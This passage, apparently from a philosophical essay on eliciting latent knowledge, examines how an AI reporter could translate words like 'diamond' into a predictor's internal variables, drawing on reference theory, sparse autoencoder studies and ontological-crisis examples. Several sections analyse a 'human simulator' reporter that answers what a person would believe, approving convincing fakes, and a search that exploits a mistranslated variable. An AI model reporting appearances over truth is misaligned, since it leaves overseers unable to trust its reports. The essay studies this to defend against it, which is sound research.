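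Cappelen and Dever resolve it by adapting Williamson's principle. They choose whichever theory of the network's content would give its interpreters the most knowledge, so the answer depends partly on the number of speculators and the bank's lending policy. This is reasonable for a credit score, which exists to inform the bank. It is more awkward for a world model that people are trying to check, because two groups of users with different interests might correctly assign different contents to the same variable. Interpreters still could not assign whatever content they liked, because a false reading gives nobody any knowledge.

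Lucie also points to one neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its first output number, 13,483, means. The bank replies that it means nothing in particular by itself. Cappelen and Dever disagree with people who dismiss such questions, but they apply their theory only to outputs and leave for later the internal states that never appear as output. The variables in the SmartVault's predictor are internal states of this kind.

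### Words that a model borrows

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (June 2025), Koch argued that names and kind terms in a language model's text have their usual referents because the model inherits them from its training text. Kripke required anyone who picks up a name from someone else to intend to use it as that person did. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but thinks that their design serves the same purpose, because developers build them to go on using words as the training text does. He also adapts Devitt's theory by replacing the thoughts that lead a person to use a name with the model's statistical data about the words that surround the name.

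Koch grants that people who introduce kind terms may need special intentions, but says this doesn't matter for models, which typically borrow such terms. His argument therefore avoids the qua problem, which concerns only grounding.

Green proposed a simpler argument in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* in August 2025. Green thinks that producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar is enough to use them with their usual meaning. Someone can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means a dog is barking, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that grammatical skill is too unspecific to connect a name with its bearer. If Koch made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happened to be called that, he would not have referred to that person.

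Green could answer that a made-up name has no usual meaning for a speaker to preserve. But then we would have to explain why "diamond" in a model's output is an English word and not a string of letters that looks like one. The natural explanation is that the model learned it from text written by English speakers, which brings back Koch's causal link.

Others reject Koch's conclusion or his argument for it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that only a speaker's intentions can determine whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model uses belong to human chains of communication, but allows, for a different reason, that the model's sentences can be true or false.

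None of this would solve the problem of the vault, even if Koch is right. When the human simulator falsely answers "Yes, the diamond is there", its word "diamond" may still refer to diamonds.

Borrowing also can't explain what an internal variable is about, because nobody used the variable before the machine did. The variable is more like a newly coined word. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss new names introduced by models as a difficulty for the view that a model's text only inherits its meaning from human text. Internal variables routinely raise this difficulty, so a theory of their content has to address grounding and the qua problem.

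### Watching a variable form

One response to scrambled translations is to look at the history of the machine's internal terms as well as their current role. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. Researchers could likewise follow the predictor through training and record when each internal term first appears. If they know the next batch of data contains cats, they can watch for a part of the network that begins to recognise cats. They would then keep this interpretation in mind as the part changes.

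Nobody could do this by hand for a large network, so the proposal is to train a reporter to imitate experts in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. For each part of the predictor, the reporter would receive that part's current state and activity, its earlier states with their interpretations, and the relevant training data. One risk is that the predictor's ontology changes so abruptly that nobody could connect the new terms with the old ones.

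This history has its own qua problem. Pictures of cats are also pictures of mammals, furry shapes and possibly sofas, so knowing when a part of the network formed during training, and on which data, doesn't tell us which of these it represents. Pat's three mislabelled borrowers and the bitcoin speculators raise the same difficulty.

Even so, developers are in a much better position than anyone studying the history of "cat". They can keep a record of every sample and foil. They can also repeat the training without the sofas, or with more tigers, and see whether the same part forms. This would be equivalent to testing what Adam would have said if a rhinoceros had come through the trees, which philosophers can only imagine. Developers might even be able to measure which features guided the network's adjustments. On Ryder's theory of the brain, those features determine whether a cell represents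 horses or animals. The qua problem is therefore probably easier to solve for a machine's variables than for human words.

Repeating the training will not separate features that developers cannot vary independently. In every scene that people can check, a diamond is present if and only if it seems present on careful inspection, so a variable learned from these scenes could represent either the presence of a diamond or the appearance of one.

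The predictor's task might help to break the tie. A variable for the stone itself would help it predict later footage, which may show a jeweller discovering the fake. This is a good reason to expect the predictor to contain such a variable, but developers would still have to work out which one it is.

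## Whether the sortal leaves one variable or many

Even if the predictor has a variable for the stone itself, the matching rule works only if no other candidate passes both of the rule's tests. We can check this for the vault, assuming for now that the sortal is true.

### The vault diamond, candidate by candidate

The guard asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Here "the diamond" stands for one particular stone, but the word "diamond" alone stands for a material. Possible sortals are "physical object" and "this stone" for the stone, and "kind of mineral" for the material. The table shows which of nine candidate variables fit each sortal. If the guard named the stone while watching the monitor, all nine pass the causal test, because some change to each one would have changed what the guard said.

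| Candidate variable | "Physical object" | "Kind of mineral" | "This stone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pixels that show a diamond | No | No | No |
| The guard's belief that the diamond is there | No | No | No |
| The whole stone, impurities included | Yes | No | Yes |
| The stone's carbon atoms without its impurities | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| The stone's carbon-12 atoms only | Yes | No | Doubtful |
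| The stone minus one surface atom | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Diamond as a material, impurities allowed | No | Yes | No |
| Pure carbon in a diamond lattice | No | Yes | No |
| Carbon-12 in a diamond lattice | No | Yes | No |

All three sortals exclude the pixels and the guard's belief. The causal test can't exclude either, because the guard sees the stone only on the monitor. This is the hybrid theory's clearest success in the vault example, since the human simulator bases its answers on the footage and on what a person would conclude from it.

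No sortal clearly leaves only one candidate. "Physical object" keeps four of the candidates in the table, and would also keep the camera and the lights, which affect what the guard sees. "This stone" excludes the equipment but may not exclude the three near-duplicates of the stone. "Kind of mineral" keeps three candidates.

A more technical sortal might help. Mineralogists' official list of mineral species has a single entry for diamond, as pure carbon in the diamond crystal structure. But Carnegie Science's *Evolutionary System of Mineralogy* also divides diamonds into several "natural kinds" by how they formed, because each process leaves its own trace elements, isotopes and defects. Popular Science reports that this project turned about 5,800 official species into more than 10,500 "mineral kinds", including nine kinds of diamond. *A comment on "An evolutionary system of mineralogy"* defends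 the official list against some of the project's criticisms but accepts that the two classifications are complementary. The sortal "mineral species" would therefore leave one candidate and "mineral kind" nine, but most people who say "diamond" have neither phrase in mind.

### Almost the same stone

The near-duplicates are far more numerous than the table suggests. A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams, and 12 grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so the stone has

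(0.2 ÷ 12) × 6 × 10²³ ≈ 10²² atoms.

Diamond has a density of about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre, so a one-carat cube would be just under 4 millimetres wide, with a surface of about 0.9 square centimetres. At roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁵ atoms per square centimetre, that surface has about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ atoms. Leaving out any one of them gives a different candidate, and leaving out any two gives about 10³⁰ more. If the predictor represents individual atoms, each of these candidates is a function of the predictor's variables.

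Philosophers call this the problem of the many. One common reply is that a large part of a stone is not a stone, so "stone" excludes the stone minus an atom. This seems right, but it requires the stone to have an exact outer edge. A diamond has hydrogen or oxygen atoms bonded to its surface, and usually a film of grease, and the people who named the stone never decided whether those atoms were part of it.

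A precise definition can put the boundary in an unexpected place. The diamond maximiser's measure counts only carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Atoms at the surface have fewer carbon neighbours, so this definition excludes the outermost layer of every diamond.

### When the choice makes no difference

The developers' choice of variable doesn't matter if a thief takes the stone. The whole stone, its carbon atoms, its carbon-12 atoms and the stone minus one surface atom all leave together, so the answer is that the diamond is gone in every case. We can call multiplicity *harmless*, for a given question and situation, if the answer is the same for every surviving candidate, and *harmful* if the answers differ. Multiplicity among the same candidates can be harmless for "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and harmful for "How many atoms does it have?"

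Suppose the thief instead replaces the stone with another real diamond of the same size and cut. The variable for the individual stone gives "no", but a variable for the material gives "yes", since there is still diamond on the pedestal. In the swaps that Christiano and colleagues describe, the thief leaves a fake, so the two variables would agree. A second real diamond would be a problem for their direct translator. If the predictor's variables record only which material is at each point in space, the translator's search finds diamond both on the pedestal and in the thief's bag.

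The sortal "this stone" gives the right answer here only if developers can find a variable that represents the same stone over time. They might have to build it from many of the predictor's variables by following the stone's unbroken path from one moment to the next. A translation of the word "diamond" alone would not contain this information.

Even near-duplicate variables can differ. Manufacturers grow diamonds from carbon-rich gas, so a thief could in principle turn the stone into gas and grow a new diamond from the same atoms. The atoms would be back on the pedestal, but most people would say the original stone no longer existed. In a real case, the Koh-i-Noor lost more than 40% of its weight when cutters reshaped it in 1852. People still regard it as the same diamond, although a variable for its original atoms would show that many of them were gone.

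Human thieves are unlikely to bother with the gas. But the vault's AI system searches through huge numbers of actions for those whose results people approve of. If its developers have chosen a slightly wrong variable, the search may favour the unusual plans in which that variable and the right one differ. So when a powerful search depends on the choice of variable, it is less safe to treat candidates as equivalent because they agree in every ordinary case.

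### Answering only when every candidate agrees

One cautious policy is to keep all the surviving candidates and let the reporter answer only when they agree:

- "Yes", if every surviving candidate gives "yes".
- "No", if every surviving candidate gives "no".
- Otherwise, a warning that the answer depends on what "diamond" means.

This policy resembles Field's treatment of Newton's word "mass", on which a sentence is true only if it is true on both readings, and false only if it is false on both. If the correct translation is among the survivors, a unanimous answer is the one that translation would give, so the policy never adds an error of its own, and developers don't need to know which survivor is correct.

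The policy even gives some protection against a poor sortal. Suppose the sortal fails to exclude a variable for whether something looks like a diamond. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, this variable gives "yes" and the variable for the diamond itself gives "no". Their disagreement triggers a warning to the guard. A developer who picked one of the two variables at random would have an even chance of being told that the diamond was safe.

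The main drawback is that the reporter will sometimes give no answer when people need one. Suppose both the stone and the material remain as candidates, and a thief swaps the owner's diamond for another. The owner would get only a warning, although almost anyone would say that the thief had stolen the diamond. The system would also have to reject some sensible plans, such as sending the stone to be recut.

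This problem grows with the number of candidates the sortal leaves. If each of 1,000 candidates had an independent 0.1% chance of yielding an odd answer, all the answers would match only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 10,000 candidates, they would almost never match. In practice agreement is much more likely, because near-duplicates of a stone nearly always yield the same answer. But one differing answer is enough to prevent a result, so it helps to remove as many candidates as possible with the sortal first.

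A majority vote would produce more answers, but the result would depend too much on how the model happens to divide things up. If a model had 10¹⁵ variants of the stone and one variable for the material, the vote would always favour the stone, but in a model without atoms it might not.

It would often be better to ask the guard whether another diamond would do. But the guard may never have considered this, and would then be deciding how to use the word rather than reporting what it already meant. Two well-known cases in the philosophy of reference suggest that ordinary use often leaves such questions open.

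### Jade and heavy water

"Jade" now covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, from the American Museum of Natural History, traces the word's history in Europe to Spanish conquistadors, who learned of a stone that Mesoamericans wore to cure colic. They called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin", and a French misprint turned this into *le jade*. By the middle of the seventeenth century, the American supply had disappeared and Europeans had forgotten the stone. They kept the name and applied it to carvings from China, most of them nephrite. In 1863 the chemist Augustin Damour analysed a Chinese carving made from a different, harder mineral, which he named jadeite. In 1881 he found that the Mesoamerican stone was also jadeite.

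Europeans first grounded "jade" in jadeite and later in nephrite, without noticing the change. Under the matching rule, both minerals would fit the word as people used it in 1850. Present usage fits a third candidate, "jadeite or nephrite", but this is two kinds of mineral rather than one, so a strict reading of the sortal would exclude it. A sortal such as "tough stone for carving" would keep it, since both minerals can usually survive a hammer blow.

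The Chinese history is more controversial. According to Levy's review of Joseph LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte regards it as a real version of Twin Earth. In his account, Chinese craftsmen had worked with nephrite for thousands of years when they encountered jadeite, and they saw at once that it was a different stone. After some debate they called it jade anyway. LaPorte concludes that the word's earlier meaning had not settled the matter, and that they could equally well have refused. On this view, scientists discover that a word is vague and then refine it, rather than discovering what it had meant all along.

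Levy is not fully convinced. If the Chinese distinguish the two stones at least some of the time, calling both "jade" may be no more significant than calling koalas "bears". Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026) has some evidence for each side. Chinese writers were already calling Burmese jadeite *yu*, the general word for jade, in about 1475, and they used about ten names for it over the next 170 years or so. But the eighteenth-century scholar Ji Yun still contrasted it with the "genuine jade" of Xinjiang, which was nephrite. Usage seems to have been unsettled for several centuries rather than fixed by a single decision, which makes it hard to defend a unique translation of *yu* in that period.

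Heavy water raises the same question about the word "water". Heavy water, or D₂O, contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. Chemists identified deuterium in the early 1930s and have since treated D₂O as a kind of water. LaPorte argues that this was another decision. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants call their ocean of D₂O "dwater" and do not regard it as water. Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, replies that this alternative was never equally good, because "dwater", used in this way, would not support reliable predictions from examined samples to new ones unless we first assumed, as Putnam did, that having the composition D₂O fixes what the word refers to.

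Massimi also points out that natural water contains so little deuterium that nobody had a sample of D₂O to name. There are about 150 deuterium atoms for every million hydrogen atoms, so only about one molecule in 44 million has two of them. If we removed all the D₂O from the model's lakes and wells, people would still have grounded "water" just as they did, so a variable for D₂O alone fails the causal test. But "water with any form of hydrogen" and "water with ordinary hydrogen only" both pass, and both are liquids. The matching rule therefore excludes only the candidate that nobody would have chosen, and leaves two that differ on whether heavy water counts as water.

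Massimi's argument shows that chemists had good reasons for their classification, but it is less clear that speakers in 1900 were already committed to it. Chemists classify elements by the number of protons, which makes D₂O a kind of water. Massimi notes that D₂O would be a separate substance if substances were classified by their thermodynamic behaviour, as the philosopher Paul Needham proposes. The difference could matter when someone asks a machine whether a tank of D₂O is full of water. A chemist may be content with "yes", but that answer could mislead someone who keeps fish, because D₂O poisons animals when it replaces enough of the water in their bodies.

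A true sortal can also turn out to fit two things that people had taken for one. Raatikainen gives the example of the African elephant, which zoologists long regarded as a single species until genetic studies around 2010 led them to recognise two. "Animal species" is true of each, so the sortal doesn't determine which of them "African elephant" had named.

If earlier use left the choice open, no single translation was correct. The reporter's warning is then the right answer to the question as the speaker understood it. By withholding a "yes" or "no", the reporter leaves out nothing that a better theory of reference could have supplied.

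### Using explanation to break ties

Before concluding that a word is unsettled, developers could try Reinikainen's test, which looks for the super-explanatory property, the one that explains most of what people perceive in the samples. Diamonds are hard, clear and sparkling, and they feel cold. Strong bonds between carbon atoms in a regular lattice explain all of this. Being a gemstone explains none of it, so the test easily excludes some overly broad candidates.

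The hybrid standard has more trouble with candidates that are too narrow. About 99% of the carbon in a natural diamond is the isotope carbon-12, so "carbon-12 in a diamond lattice" explains hardness and sparkle about as well as "carbon in a diamond lattice". We could break this tie by choosing the broadest variable that still explains the vast majority of the features. This rule would leave out the isotope, which adds almost nothing to the explanation of hardness. It would also allow impurities, since yellow diamonds with nitrogen and blue ones with boron are also hard and sparkling.

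Heat conduction is the difficult case, because here the isotopes do make a difference. Diamond conducts heat about five times as well as copper, which is why it feels cold and why jewellers can test a stone with a heated probe. The heavier carbon-13 atoms interfere with the vibrations that carry heat through the lattice, and reducing their share from about 1% to less than 0.1% raises the conductivity at room temperature by roughly half.

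Whether isotopes belong in the explanation depends on how precisely we describe the feature. The carbon lattice is enough to explain why diamond conducts heat very well, but to explain the exact rate at which a stone conducts heat, we also need to know how much carbon-13 it contains. A person's fingers and a jeweller's probe detect only that diamond conducts heat very well, while a predictor that tracks temperatures in the vault might represent the exact rate. Developers would therefore have to describe the features no more or less precisely than speakers could perceive them. Otherwise, the explanation would pick out whichever variables help the machine predict.

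This gives a sensible result for most people. It could give a different one for engineers who use diamond to cool electronics and measure its conductivity exactly. They may well need a word for isotopically pure diamond, and a translation that suits them might not suit a jeweller.

The test doesn't help when a thief swaps one real diamond for another, because both stones have the same lattice, which explains the same features in each. Super-explanatory properties can help choose between kinds, but telling two members of a kind apart requires information about where each has been.

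### Whether learned features have a natural grain

So far we have made up the candidates from what we know about diamonds. In a real network, developers have to find the candidates, and how many they find may depend on their tools. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates the activity inside a larger one as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a dictionary. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and limit or penalise the number of latents that are active at once.

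If the larger network had one natural set of variables, we might expect a big enough dictionary to find it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with eight dictionaries for the small language model GPT-2, containing from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the approximation improved. Some latents improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse by repeating information it already had. Many of these were narrower versions of one existing latent, a pattern called feature splitting. In an earlier example that Leask and colleagues cite, a latent for base64 text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

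Some latents in the larger dictionaries instead combined several from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latents of one dictionary. It represented each latent as a combination of about four of 2,304 more basic items, and accounted for about 55% of the variation among the latents. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into items that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model shown descriptions of a latent's basic items could pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

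Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. Divisibility may not matter much for translating human words, since "water" refers to water even though water is made of hydrogen and oxygen. The bigger worry is that the list of candidates changes with the dictionary's size, so the matching rule could leave one candidate at one size and three at another.

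More recent evidence is more encouraging. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large models that turn texts into lists of numbers. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. With principal component analysis, an older statistical method, the overlap was typically about 1% and never more than 15%.

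Peng and colleagues also found cases where splitting reversed. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, presumably because narrower latents were activating on some of those words instead, but it recovered in still larger dictionaries. The temporary drop in accuracy disappeared when they allowed more latents to be active at once in the smaller dictionaries. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

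These results are good evidence that much of what a sparse autoencoder finds belongs to the network and not just to the tool, but they do not show that each human word has one variable. The largest dictionary contained over 114,000 pairs in which one latent was a narrower version of another, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A developer who wanted to translate "potato" would find stable latents at all three levels and still need something like a sortal to choose among them.

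Whether two latents match can depend on whether their directions or their activity are compared. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can stand for exactly the same direction and never be active together, or stand for unrelated directions and always be active together. In practice the two measures may disagree less. Leask and colleagues found that, for two of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the measures agreed closely once the directions were fairly similar, and Peng and colleagues still found matches for 60% to 66% of latents when they compared activity instead of direction.

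Suvorikova and colleagues also work out the mathematics of an ideal split, which shows how a search for one-to-one matches can fail. Suppose one latent responds to all gemstones, and another dictionary splits it into three latents that are never active together. If a narrower latent accounts for a share *s* of the original's mean squared activity, the similarity between the two is √*s*. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give similarities of about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.7, only the largest would count as a match, although the three together reproduce the original perfectly. This is a good reason to include functions of several variables among the candidates.

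Splitting can also occur when nothing in the data calls for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks (2026)*, a review, describes a result in which the training objective favours split latents even though the underlying features have no finer structure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* shows that accurately approximating a feature requires splitting it if it needs more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active at once. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers (2026)* studies a related tool that represents each feature with a block of directions. Features split arbitrarily among blocks even when there were as many blocks as features, and allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. With eight active blocks for inputs containing four features, no feature stayed in a single block.

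This result and the finding by Peng and colleagues that a looser limit prevents splitting are both compatible with the view that the limit should be close to the number of features present. The two results may seem to conflict, but they come from different tools. Researchers know the number of features when they have built the data themselves, but nobody knows it for a large network with a messy world model.

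A related problem, absorption, could mean that no single latent matches the concept. In some cases the latent for a general concept fails to activate because a narrower latent activates instead. For example, a latent for diamonds might respond to clear stones but not to blue ones, which activate a separate latent. If a blue diamond is on the pedestal and the reporter consults only the first latent, it will answer that there is no diamond. The correct translation is "either latent is active", and developers will miss it if they examine latents one at a time.

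The theory that Peng and colleagues propose also requires that features not always occur together in the data, because no dictionary can separate two features that do. In the vault scenes that people can judge, a diamond's presence and its appearance always occur together. But a sparse autoencoder doesn't need human labels, so developers could also train it on the predictor's activity in scenes that would fool everyone. If enough of those scenes contain fakes, the stone and its appearance might end up in separate latents, and the developers would still have to work out which one represents the mineral.

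## What a false sortal does to the translation

Every sortal we have applied to the vault's diamond so far was true of it. But people could be wrong about what sort of thing a diamond is, and a better world model might then contain nothing that fits their sortal. John Wentworth describes this dilemma in *The Pointers Problem*, using the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI system that uses this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the happiness of ghosts may not be defined in it.

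### An agent restricted to atoms

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example from physics in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. Suppose the programmers who build the diamond maximiser know about atoms but not nuclei, and give it a model in which atoms are the smallest things. Each atom has a type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The program counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms, and acts to maximise that number.

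Yudkowsky's design, AIXI-atomic, is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with vast computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of indivisible atoms and has a fixed rule for working out what its webcam would record in each.

Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so the webcam will eventually record experiments that don't fit the programmers' physics. The agent cannot give up indivisible atoms, so it has to explain the results with more of them. It could suppose that countless atoms happen to move in the right ways, but it would have to specify each coincidence separately. A much simpler explanation is that an enormous computer built of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows.

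If so, the diamonds in our world are only data in that computer and contain no type-6 atoms. The agent's goal applies to the universe outside the simulation, so it will try to make more diamond there. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what behaviour would result, but we have no reason to expect the agent to fill our world with diamonds.

Allowing the agent to believe in quarks would not help if its goal still counted only indivisible carbon atoms. Its expected amount of diamond from an action *a* would be

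P(quarks) × 0 + Σ P(h) × D(h, a),

where h ranges over universes of indivisible atoms and D(h, a) is the amount of diamond in h after the action. Even if the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a universe of quarks, that universe contributes zero whatever it does, so its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.0001%. This is why Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about "fundamental" carbon. The version that believes in quarks is also closer to the SmartVault, where the predictor can learn any physics but the human word may come with an outdated theory attached.

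Programmers who used today's physics would avoid this particular mistake, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something beneath them. Yudkowsky also expects the problem to arise long before a machine discovers new physics, because the machine may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

In comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano replied that the difficulty is largely an artefact of the example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and specify what diamond is in it. He thinks everyone agrees that this approach is a dead end. A system that had learned what a "programmer" is from experience could presumably relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. This is a good reason not to treat AIXI-atomic as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about translation, because a reporter that learns "diamond" from people's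 answers may learn to be a human simulator.

### What the reporter would answer

Suppose the people who grounded "diamond" thought of it as a "solid made of indivisible atoms", and the guard asks, "Is the diamond there?" The matching rule requires a variable that the groundings depend on and that satisfies the sortal.

If the predictor represents only nuclei, electrons and fields, nothing satisfies the sortal, so the rule yields no candidate. A reporter that treats "diamond" as an empty word will answer "no" in every scene, even when the diamond is in plain view, and people would notice immediately.

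A restricted model like AIXI-atomic's does contain solids made of indivisible atoms, namely the parts of the giant computer. These parts also pass the causal test, because changing them could have changed what the simulated jewellers did. If the rule picked a steel beam in the computer's frame, the reporter would still answer "yes" after a thief had visibly emptied the pedestal. If it picked the part of the computer's memory that stores an image of a diamond, the reporter would be right in every scene that people can judge, but would also answer "yes" to a convincing fake.

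Miasma shows that an ordinary model can also contain strange candidates. People who blamed disease on miasma thought of it as bad air, and the air around marshes and sewers really was bad. The stench helped cause them to use the word, so a variable for stench passes both tests. A reporter with this translation would report no miasma at a party in a clean house where ten guests caught the flu, but plenty beside a blocked drain where nobody was ill. Believers in miasma might question the first answer, but they would probably accept the second.

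The sortal could also change without anyone intending it. Training might produce a reporter that applies "diamond" to a solid made of atoms with nuclei, as we would want, or one that applies it to anything that looks like a diamond on camera. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar danger for people who adopt a machine's superior model. The new model might keep the familiar variables but change their meaning. They consider this just as bad as throwing the variables away, or worse if people don't notice.

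| What the reporter applies "diamond" to | Diamond in view | Pedestal visibly empty | Convincing fake | Would people notice an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No | Yes |
| A beam in the giant computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The memory that stores the image | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A solid made of atoms with nuclei | Yes | No | No | No error in these scenes |
| Anything that looks like a diamond | Yes | No | Yes | No |

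To a philosopher of language, a word with no referent is the most complete failure, but it is among the easiest for the vault's owners to catch. They are in more danger from a translation that seems to work.

### Carbon-14

Suppose the programmers do notice, and replace "type-6 atom" with a definition in terms of nuclei. They now have to decide which nuclei count. Carbon-14 has six protons, like all carbon, but eight neutrons instead of the usual six. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

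Carbon-14 counts as carbon if carbon is defined as a nucleus with six protons, but not if the definition also requires six neutrons. The old model had a single type for carbon, so it doesn't favour either definition. Chemists could leave a similar question about lead open for a decade, but a program that has to count diamonds needs an answer straight away. The answer could matter, because a maximiser that counted carbon-14 might make diamonds that slowly decayed.

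Yudkowsky argues that such choices can be value-laden, and compares carbon-14 with chimpanzees. Most people apply "person" to whole human beings without thinking about their parts. If we redefined the word in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, we would implicitly decide whether chimpanzees are persons. Chimpanzees have smaller frontal cortexes than we do and no recursive language, but they can plan and feel empathy. We could know all these facts and still disagree about how much to care about them.

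This seems exaggerated for the diamond in the vault, whose owner is unlikely to have any view about isotopes. It is much more plausible for "person", where a theory of reference can't make the choice for us if earlier use left it open. Arbital suggests that researchers first work out how to redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and then how a system should identify the unclear cases and ask about them.

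Christiano and colleagues hope to avoid most of these choices by asking only questions with clear answers. They argue that if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. That is reasonable for protecting people, but chimpanzees are an unclear case today.

### Repairing the translation

The simplest repair is to fall back on a broader sortal. Developers could list "solid made of indivisible atoms" followed by "solid", and have the matching rule move down the list whenever it finds no candidate. Nobody has to know that the first sortal is false. But the rule also stops if it finds a strange candidate. With "bad air" at the top of the list, it finds the stench and never reaches a broader sortal such as "cause of disease". The broader sortal may also be true of too many things, as it may be for human speakers.

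They could instead ignore the sortal and look for whatever plays the causal role that people gave to diamonds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends something similar for the things people value. When X turns out to be composed of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Heat turned out to be the disordered motion of particles, but that is no reason to say that nothing is hot. Someone who learns that the Sun doesn't go round the Earth should use "Sun" for the fusion reactor instead of concluding that there is no Sun. The entry presents this as advice about what to value, not as a discovery about what anyone's words meant.

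For "miasma", the causal role picks out the virus, which is the translation Christiano and colleagues want. But sometimes two things share a role. Arbital gives the example of people who had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth. And something almost always fills the role, even when we would rather say that the word refers to nothing. Villagers who blamed witches for their dead cattle would hear from the reporter that a witch had been at work whenever a cattle disease struck. The reporter would have identified the real cause but left the villagers' most dangerous belief uncorrected, and they would go looking for the witch.

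The role also has to exclude fakes, which produce the same footage as real diamonds. Christiano and colleagues suggest how to do this in an example about a chair. A machine that represents only constantly changing fields has no single object that stays the same from one minute to the next. It should still say "yes" when asked whether this is the chair someone was sitting on a minute ago, because people explain why it looks the same by saying it is the same chair. If somebody had swapped the chair for a lookalike, the explanation would instead be that they had chosen a good match.

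They extend the idea to a strawberry an AI system made from scratch. It may be unclear whether it counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't come from a strawberry plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant. People could trace this history back to a time before the system had done anything unusual. This is probably the best repair for the vault, because it requires an ordinary history for comparison but no correct theory of what diamonds are. Developers would still need a way to tell from the predictor's variables whether two histories are of the same kind.

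The system could also ask its programmers what they meant. Yudkowsky notes that the original problem might then reappear, since a system that defines programmers as things made of indivisible carbon would not find any. This hardly affects a reporter, which can display its question on a screen no matter how the predictor represents people. A more serious difficulty is that the words it uses to describe the options also need translating.

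### Naming the nearest thing

Finally, the reporter could say that the category has no instances and name whatever comes closest: "Nothing here is made of indivisible atoms, but the nearest thing to what you call a diamond is on the pedestal." This answer corrects the guard's mistake and is still useful, but it requires a measure of closeness between the human's model and the machine's.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed such a measure for models with a finite number of states. The old and new models have the same possible actions and sensor readings. A program searches for a function φ from the new states to the old ones, and another function back, that let each model predict the other's behaviour and sensor readings as accurately as possible. If U was the agent's utility function on the old states, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)).

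In de Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four places, then discovers that the corridor has five. The best of ten runs matched the ends and the places next to them with their counterparts in the old corridor, and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old middle places. The agent would therefore go to the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as we would hope.

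de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. Colthurst (2013) objects that a goal translated in this way may be well defined without being the goal that was really wanted. He also thinks we rarely need to construct φ, because evidence for a new ontology usually shows how it relates to the old one. Relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities. That is a fair description of physicists, but a predictor can learn a better model without producing any such explanation for people to read.

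In the vault, de Blanc's method has two further problems. It matches every new state with some old state or mixture of states, even when none is close, unless developers add a cut-off. It also favours matches between states in which the camera shows the same thing. Suppose the guard's model has only two states: the diamond is present and the camera shows it, or the pedestal is bare. The predictor's model has a third, in which a perfect fake is on the pedestal and the camera shows what looks like a diamond. The closest match for the fake is "diamond present", which is the human simulator's answer. Adding an action that exposes fakes, such as a jeweller's test, would help with the fakes that people know how to detect.

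Nobody has much evidence about how such matching would work for more complicated concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes a leading line of research on concepts shared between minds for reusing a few examples, such as dogs, trees and a container of gas, and very rarely discussing friendship or goodness.

### When nobody can tell that the sortal is false

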